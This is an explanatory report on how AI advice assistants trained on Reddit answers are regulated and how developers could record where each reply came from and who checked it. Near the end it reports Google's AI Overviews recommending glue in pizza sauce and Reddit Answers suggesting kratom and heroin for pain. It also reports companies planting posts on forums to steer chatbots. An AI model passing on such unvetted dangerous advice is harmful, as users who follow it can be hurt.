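The imaginary company probably wouldn't have to publish anything. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose each question and answer comes to 400 tokens and the company trains on the whole set three times, for 60 million tokens in total. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning takes roughly 0.0004% as much computing. The company would need more than 80,000 times as much data to reach the threshold.

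If the original provider did the Reddit training itself, what the public learns depends on how it got the answers:

- **Scraping.** The provider lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Reddit would appear if it supplied enough text, but only as "reddit.com", because r/legaladvice is not a separate domain.
- **A public dataset.** The provider names a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, such as text. MedRedQA, with 51,000 short answers, would fall far below this in a large model. Dolma, with three trillion tokens, might exceed it, and a curious reader could then find the Reddit filters in Dolma's own documentation.
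- **A licence.** The provider states whether it has commercial agreements with rightsholders or their representatives, and for which media. It doesn't have to name them.

A provider that pays Reddit may therefore reveal less about its Reddit data than one that scrapes the site. The form's required questions on data processing cover copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so a provider can complete it without mentioning votes, verified flair or whether the answers were right.

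### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their developers to have data management practices that cover where the data came from, how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and any gaps that matter. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also take account of where people will use the system. A developer of a health assistant for German patients, for example, would have to consider whether replies containing the US Poison Control number were suitable training data.

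These are the right questions to ask about forum data, but the rules cover high-risk AI, which leaves out most consumer advice, such as chatbots that advise tenants or savers. Legal AI is high-risk when judges, or people acting on their behalf, use it to research or apply the law. Financial AI is high-risk mainly when it assesses people's creditworthiness or helps price life and health insurance.

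A health assistant can count as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. That usually depends on whether the developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The developer then has to prepare technical documentation describing where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled the data. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

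The rules for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. The Act originally scheduled them for August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, covers more of these assistants. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. According to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering at least twelve topics. These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also state whether they bought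 or licensed the data, and whether they cleaned or modified it and, if so, why.

Unlike the EU's summary requirement, AB 2013 applies to the company that fine-tunes the model. The statute counts fine-tuning as training, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. It sets no minimum amount of computing.

The weakness is the level of detail. The imaginary company might post this:

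> We fine-tuned the system on about 50,000 questions and answers from public online forums, collected between 2014 and 2022 and filtered to improve quality.

A regulator could object that this describes a kind of source without naming one. Adding "including Reddit" would probably answer the objection. A tenant who read the revised notice still wouldn't know that the answers came from r/legaladvice, that votes had selected them or that no lawyer had read them. None of the twelve topics covers the expertise of whoever wrote or checked the data.

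Answers to the question about personal information may also be misleading. AB 2013 uses the definition of personal information in California's privacy law, which excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public. A company might therefore say that a collection of r/AskDocs posts contains no personal information, although the posts give people's ages, symptoms and medicines.

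The statute sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

### Source attributes in US health software

The US government certifies software for electronic health records through the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's 2024 rule, part of a wider update of the certification programme, covers "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that learn patterns from training data and produce a prediction or recommendation to support a decision (ONC, 2024).

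A developer must disclose facts called source attributes for each such tool it supplies with certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer, funding, intended use and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The required details include the criteria for including or excluding training data and how relevant the data is to the setting where clinicians will use the tool. Users must be able to view a plain-language version within the software.

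For a dataset like MedRedQA, a developer writing a candid entry would explain how it used votes and verified flair to pick each answer. A clinician could learn a lot from that. But a chatbot that patients open on their phones is not part of certified health software, so its maker has no duty to write such an entry. The rule also doesn't cover legal or financial assistants.

Even this limited requirement may disappear. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and took comments until 27 February 2026. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal would "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which ONC calls an AI "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and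 the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation.

The removal would take effect on the same date as the final rule, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. No final rule appears to have followed by December 2026. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (January 2026) described the source attributes as a current requirement.

ONC's point about utility has merit, because a description that clinicians never open can't improve their decisions. But it is a weaker reason to stop collecting the information, since a hospital choosing a product could still use it.

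The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, comes closest to asking developers who checked their data. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices tell the agency, when they apply to sell a device, how they collected and annotated their data and what expertise the annotators had. The draft is not binding, and a general advice chatbot may not count as a medical device.

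### What users of the assistant would learn

This table applies the four questions to the imaginary company and its 50,000 answers. The second row assumes that the model's original provider did the Reddit training.

| Rule | Was Reddit used? | Which communities? | How were answers chosen? | Who checked them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary, fine-tuning company | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |
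| EU public summary, original provider that scraped Reddit | Public, if Reddit supplied enough text | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| EU high-risk rules, once they apply to medical devices | Regulators only | Regulators only | Regulators only | Regulators, in part |
| California's AB 2013 | Public, probably | No disclosure | Public, in general terms | No disclosure |
| US health-software rule | Clinicians, probably | Clinicians, perhaps | Clinicians, in part | No disclosure |

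AB 2013 is the only law that requires the company to publish information about the training data for the legal and financial versions of the assistant. The developer could face more demanding questions about the health version, but mostly from regulators or hospital software users. No rule would require the developer to tell the public which subreddits supplied the answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has voluntary documentation that lists its forums and selection rules. A developer who published similar documentation would go well beyond the legal minimum.

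### Who holds the rights in a reply?

A summary that names Reddit would not show whether the company was allowed to use the answers. Under Reddit's User Agreement, people keep any ownership rights they have in their posts and give Reddit a broad, non-exclusive licence that it can pass on to others. In the deposit thread, Ash still owns the copyright in the reply to the tenant and could publish it elsewhere, but Reddit can also license it to an AI company without asking Ash again. Copyright protects Ash's wording, but not the claim that the deadline is thirty days.

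Until 2023, researchers could get Reddit data in bulk from the Pushshift archive. That year Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access and began charging large users of its API, the interface through which other programs request posts. At the announced price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, 50,000 answers would cost only $12, even at one request per answer. Permission is a larger obstacle than the price, because Reddit's API terms forbid training AI models on users' posts without the rightsholders' consent.

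Reddit now sells that access. Fortune (2024) reported agreements with Google, OpenAI and other AI developers, and valued the deals signed in January 2024 at $203 million over several years. By September 2025, Reddit was in early talks with Google about a new agreement that would also encourage more people to contribute to Reddit's forums, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025).

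Investors were expecting Reddit to sign more licensing deals. Its shares had their worst fall on record after an earnings report that included no new ones, The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported in August. Licensing brings in much less than advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, "other revenue", the category that includes data licensing, was $48 million out of $895 million, or about 5%, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). It had still grown 35% in a year.

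Reddit is also restricting what people can read without an account. It planned to begin testing a logged-in-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping its content, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). The homepage will stay open to everyone, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). If Reddit extends the restriction, outsiders will find it harder to check a disclosed source against the original thread.

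### Reddit's lawsuits over scraping

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had taken users' posts, without permission, to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Reddit brought five claims under state law, including breach of contract and unjust enrichment. It did not sue for copyright infringement.

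Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic said that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in users' posts, so it had "artfully" presented copyright-like claims as contract and tort claims. If that argument had succeeded, federal copyright law might have blocked Reddit's claims.

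In March 2026 the federal court rejected Anthropic's argument and returned the case to state court (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Judge Trina Thompson concluded that Reddit's terms applied to Anthropic and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The ruling did not decide whether Anthropic owes Reddit anything.

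In a second case, Reddit accuses SerpApi of illegally scraping posts and selling them to Perplexity, an AI search company, for training. A federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

These cases matter to the imaginary company even if copyright law would permit its training, because a developer could be liable for how it obtained the answers if Reddit's contract claims succeed. Ash, whose reply might be among those answers, is not a party to either case.

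### The developers' case against fuller disclosure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. Its central argument is that the details of a training set are trade secrets. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop their models. The same motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), argued that developers spend significant time and money finding good data, and that the law is too vague and takes this value from them without compensation.

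The trade-secret argument has some merit for the exact proportions of each source in a large model's training data and the filters applied to them, because a competitor who knew these could avoid many expensive experiments. It is much weaker for the name of a forum, since every AI company already knows that r/personalfinance exists. The score thresholds used for the academic datasets SHP, MedRedQA and SocialFinanceQA have also been published. CAIDP, a US advocacy group, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as proprietary.

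The cost of disclosure also depends on the size of the training set. Tracing every document in a web-scale collection would be expensive, and the records may no longer exist. A company that trained on 50,000 answers from a few subreddits already has the list of forums and the selection rule in its own code. If nobody checked the answers, the company can report that at no cost.

California defends the law as a way to inform consumers. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator behind it, said people could use the disclosures to compare AI systems. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general told the appeals court in July 2026 that the law requires developers to disclose "important factual information". In its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more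 broadly that technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly affect what people read and know.

Few people with an urgent question about a deposit will read a training data notice first. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups are more likely to use one, and they could warn everyone else. But if the notice lists only "public online forums" as a source, they won't have enough detail to know which system to test for advice based on another state's law.

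A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, the judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026. The outcome may depend on how strictly the appeals court reviews laws that compel companies to speak. US courts are generally more willing to uphold requirements to state plain facts about a product than other requirements to speak. Lawfare notes that the court's approach could also affect other AI transparency laws.

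Legal risk is probably developers' best practical reason for saying little. In its complaint against Anthropic, Reddit cited a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers had identified subreddits with high-quality training data. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that it is safer not to publish such lists. Admitting that no lawyer or doctor had checked the answers could also help someone who sued after following bad advice.

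The AI Act's introductory text says that the public summary of training data should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while protecting trade secrets. At least for copyright, then, the summary is partly meant to expose developers to lawsuits over how they obtained their data.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid some of these problems, and the EU already uses it for high-risk systems. A regulator could see the subreddits and selection rules without revealing them to competitors, and could order the company to fix a dataset full of outdated deadlines. To help tenants and savers, legislators would have to extend this disclosure to consumer legal and financial assistants, which the high-risk rules leave out.

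## What a provenance record for advice should contain

A developer can keep better records than the law requires. A provenance record stores who wrote a piece of training data, when, where, with what expertise and under what rights. Most proposed records describe a whole dataset. That works for a licence that covers everything in the dataset, but it doesn't distinguish a post with the right deposit deadline for Texas from one a few rows away with the wrong deadline for New York.

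### Records for whole datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dataset creators answer a set of questions about why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet describing its test results and recommended uses.

Several of the datasheet questions suit advice. One asks what information is missing from individual entries, and for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset the answer would include the asker's location. Another asks whether anyone verified what people reported about themselves. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change the design if a question is awkward to answer. They also state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance.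 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends keeping training datasets out of a registry if they lack a datasheet.

Many dataset creators never write a provenance record, so Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) documented other people's datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections, including the Stanford preferences, and recorded each one's sources, creators, licence, topics and date. More than 70% of the licences were unspecified on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

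Two of the audit's fields are too coarse for advice. The "creators" field lists the institutions that built the dataset, not the people who answered the questions. The date field gives when those institutions published their work, so a 2014 reply in a dataset released in 2023 is dated 2023.

The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, designed its standard for companies that supply or acquire data. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists the standard's eight areas: source, lineage (what has happened to the data since), legal rights, privacy, recency, type of data, intended use and restrictions. The standards body OASIS is now developing the standard further and, according to its *Technical Committee Charter*, plans tags for databases, tables and columns. A column tag can record that all the replies came from Reddit, but it can't distinguish Ash's replies from Cal's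 because they are in the same column. The charter also excludes misinformation from its scope, on the expectation that users of the data will judge that for themselves.

The charter cites IBM tests in which the standard reduced the time needed to clear outside data by 58%. This is a practical reason to keep records, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of the data. The standard is unfinished. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft to public review until 12 June.

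Stanford Justice Innovation, a legal design group, wrote criteria for judging legal help one answer at a time. The group did not write them for documenting training data, but they cover much of what the other proposals leave out. Under these criteria, an answer should be specific to the user's jurisdiction, ask for missing facts such as location, and get deadlines right. Its source should be run by legal experts and based in the user's area.

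The group describes the source criteria as a proxy for quality. Because the criteria apply to organisations, they could exclude a correct reply from a local attorney on Reddit and accept an error on a legal aid website.

| Proposal | What it describes | Unit | Could it tell Ash's reply from Cal's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection, labelling, upkeep | Dataset | No |
| Data Provenance Initiative audit | Source, creators, licence, topics, publication date | Dataset | No |
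| Data & Trust Alliance standard | Source, history, rights, privacy, permitted uses | Dataset, table or column | No |
| Stanford criteria | Accuracy, place, clarity, expertise of the source | Answer | Yes, by content |

### A record for one reply

A developer can combine these proposals into a record for each reply and keep the dataset's datasheet as a cover page. The record for Ash's reply to the tenant might look like this.

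| Field | Entry for Ash's reply | Failure it would catch | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Asker's state: named on day three. State whose law the reply gives: unknown | Jurisdiction mismatch | Under 1 cent to 36 cents for a model to read the thread |
| Date and law in force | Date of posting; no statute cited | A rule that has since changed | Date: free. Law: a few minutes of expert time per rule |
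| Credential, and who checked it | None | A guess that passes for professional advice | Free if the forum checks credentials, otherwise impractical |
| Selection rule and votes | Score of 212; posted within the hour; passed a minimum of 10 | Early or purchased votes that pass for quality | Free |
| Expert review | None | A confident error | About $0.30 to over $10 |
| Correction or deletion | Corrected by Ash on day three, in a separate comment | Training on advice its writer has withdrawn | A fresh download before each training run |
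| Rights | Ash owns the wording; Reddit can license it | Use without permission | Low when collecting, high years later |
| Person or machine | Unknown | Machine text that passes for experience | Free for old threads, unreliable for new ones |

The place field needs two entries, one for the asker's location and one for the place whose law the reply describes, because they may not match. If the developer stored only the tenant's state with Ash's answer, the model would learn that her state has a thirty-day deadline, which is worse than learning the deadline with no state attached. With both entries, a simple program can discard replies where the two differ and send those with a blank entry to a reviewer.

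A link to the specific rule is a more useful record of the law in force than a date alone. If 300 replies rely on New York's deposit law, a lawyer can check that law's history once, and the developer can then flag every reply from before the 2019 change. The same approach works for a medical guideline or a tax year's contribution limit.

The credential field should record the adviser's profession, who checked it and when. A single "verified expert" label would hide the difference between a credential check on r/AskDocs and a "quality contributor" title on r/legaladvice.

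Votes are easy to record, but people can also buy them cheaply. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller that charges two cents per upvote. At that price, raising a new comment to the Stanford dataset's minimum score would cost two cents, and buying the ten-point lead that SocialFinanceQA requires would cost 20 cents. The advertised price doesn't show how many purchased votes survive Reddit's checks. A developer who stores the collection time can at least download the score again later and see whether Reddit has removed any votes.

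Expert review is the most expensive field. If an American lawyer charges $125 an hour and needs five minutes per reply, reviewing 50,000 replies costs about $521,000. A random sample is much cheaper. To estimate an error rate of around 20% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 683

replies, at a cost of about $7,100. The sample would leave most of the individual errors in place, but it would supply the error rate that nearly all the advice datasets lack. Reviewers should also record what they checked, since a reply can pass for tone and fail on the deadline.

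Corrections are easier to find than the deposit thread might suggest. A program can look for later comments by the same writer in the same thread. This search would find Ash's one-line correction, even though the comment scored only 1.

### Machine-written and planted replies

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that, on average, about 5% of Reddit's content may be AI-generated, compared with up to 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert, who moderates r/AskHistorians, partly credits volunteer moderators for the low figure. *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Reddit also uses language models to find spam, and that the company says it detects about 25,000 new bot posts and comments a day.

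These figures are snapshots, so they don't show how fast the share is growing, and an advice forum may be well above or below the average. The share must have been much lower before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the date of a reply is the easiest evidence to get of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Nearly everything in MedRedQA, SocialFinanceQA and the Stanford preferences is older than ChatGPT. A developer who collects newer threads to keep up with changes in the law can't rely on the date to show that a person probably wrote a reply.

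Detection software is a poor substitute when most replies come from people. Suppose that 5% of replies are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of human replies. The share of flagged replies that are really machine-written is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

About half of the writers flagged as AI would be people, so the record should store the detector's name and score and allow "unknown" as an answer. Many replies are also mixed, such as a nurse's own advice after a chatbot has corrected the grammar.

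Advice from people with something to sell may be a bigger problem than advice written by machines. Chatbots cite Reddit more than most other sources, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so companies have a reason to plant recommendations there. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were spamming the forum to influence chatbots' answers.

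An employee who types a promotional post by hand would pass a check for whether a person or a machine wrote it. A field for commercial interest would help only when the writer admits the interest or a moderator discovers it, so the developer also needs to record which topics a forum's moderators have restricted, and since when.

### Anonymous people and deleted posts

A detailed record can expose the people who wrote the thread. Suppose a patient mentions a town of 20,000 people, their sex and their exact age, and has a condition that affects one person in 500. If about one resident in 80 is that age, the expected number of matches is

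20,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/500 = 0.25.

The patient is then probably the only person in town who fits the description. A doctor's specialty and state could also identify the doctor. The post may already contain these details, but a database makes them searchable across thousands of posts.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording only as much location as the answer depends on. Medical advice often needs only the country, for emergency numbers and the names of medicines. Advice on deposit law needs the state, and sometimes the city. Developers can also replace usernames with random codes and still check whether one doctor wrote a tenth of the answers. But a code links a person's posts together, so developers should keep the detailed records inside the company and publish only totals in the datasheet.

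Deletion is harder to handle. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people can withdraw consent and whether the dataset has a time limit, but Mahari and colleagues describe training as "largely irreversible". If an asker deletes a post about an illness, a developer can remove it from a retrieval system the same day and leave it out of the next training run. But the current model's parameters don't change unless the developer retrains it or finds a reliable way to remove what it learned from the post.

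The record lets the developer remove deleted posts before the next training run. The developer compares the stored thread IDs with the live forum, drops anything missing, and keeps only its ID and deletion date so that an old backup can't restore the text. Someone may delete a reply because it was wrong or because they are leaving Reddit, and the forum doesn't show which, but the developer should drop the reply in either case. A company that can't undo past training should say so and not promise that deletion removes everything.

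### Assistants that quoted bad advice

Neither a complete record nor a link to the source makes an answer right. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews answered a question about cheese sliding off pizza by recommending "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" in the sauce. According to Digital Trends, the source was an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke.

Google (2024) said it had designed the summaries to show only information that top web results support, with links for further reading. The glue answer met that standard because the Reddit comment did recommend glue. Google then limited its use of satire, and its use of user-generated content in answers that could mislead people. In mid-June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue as a persistent recommendation.

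Some bad AI advice is more plausible than putting glue on a pizza. In October 2025, Reddit Answers, the site's own AI assistant, offered a page on managing pain without opioids beside a thread in r/FamilyMedicine. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that the page suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators link to liver damage and seizures. A healthcare worker who tested the feature found that the first post it cited told people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025).

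When a user asked about heroin for pain, the assistant attributed its most alarming claim to "One Redditor", who said the drug had saved their life but also led to addiction, according to Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*. The attribution was accurate, but someone in severe pain could still take the claim as encouragement. The healthcare worker also worried that people would think the forum endorsed the answers because they appeared there.

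Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that moderators could not turn off Reddit Answers or flag a dangerous answer. In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beside posts.

None of these reports describes anyone who followed the advice and came to harm, but that is only mildly reassuring. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) points out that when AI health guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, and people have no channel for reporting it.

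Google has since dropped "What People Suggest", a feature that relied even more openly on strangers. It launched in March 2025 and summarised health tips from Reddit, Quora and X, according to TechSpot. KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* relays a March 2026 report that Google removed it. Google denies that safety or quality was the reason, so the removal is not good evidence that the idea failed.

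Links helped in both earlier cases, but mainly after the answer had appeared. People traced the glue advice to a joke, and the healthcare worker could open the kratom post and warn others. A link is little help to someone who never opens it, or who opens it and finds a stranger sincerely giving the same wrong advice.

The link may not support the claim. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis in which the cited source did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. If the same rate held for forum advice, and 80% of the cited replies were correct, about 8/9 × 80% ≈ 71% of claims would be both supported and correct.

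A provenance record is more useful for filtering posts before the assistant answers than for labelling the answer afterwards. A developer could block any forum reply about medicines or food safety that has neither a verified credential nor an expert review. That rule would have blocked the glue post and probably the kratom and heroin posts. It would also block good tips from experienced patients. That loss seems acceptable for advice about stopping medication, but not for advice about what to take to hospital.

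### What the user should see

Most people would ignore an eight-field record beneath every answer. They need the facts that could change what they do next, which for the tenant are the place, the date and whether anyone qualified has checked the advice. An assistant that looks up threads could tell her:

> A 2021 Reddit reply gives a thirty-day deadline under Texas law. No lawyer has reviewed it. Which state are you in?

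The record is better without the vote score. The score would look like a measure of accuracy, and 212 votes would make Ash's deadline more persuasive without making it more likely to apply to her.

An assistant that saw forum threads only during training can't truthfully cite one. It can still state the place and year it is assuming, and look up the current statute before giving a deadline. If it cites a thread it found after writing the answer, the user should be able to tell that the thread supports the answer but may not be its source.

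Stanford Justice Innovation's criteria also include a warning about possible mistakes and a suggestion to consult a local lawyer. A warning based on the provenance record can be more useful than a standard disclaimer because it can describe a specific problem, such as a reply that predates a change in the law.

The tenant should also be able to report a wrong answer, and the developer should keep the answer with the records of any replies it used. The developer could then use one report about a deposit deadline to find every other stored reply that relies on the same rule.
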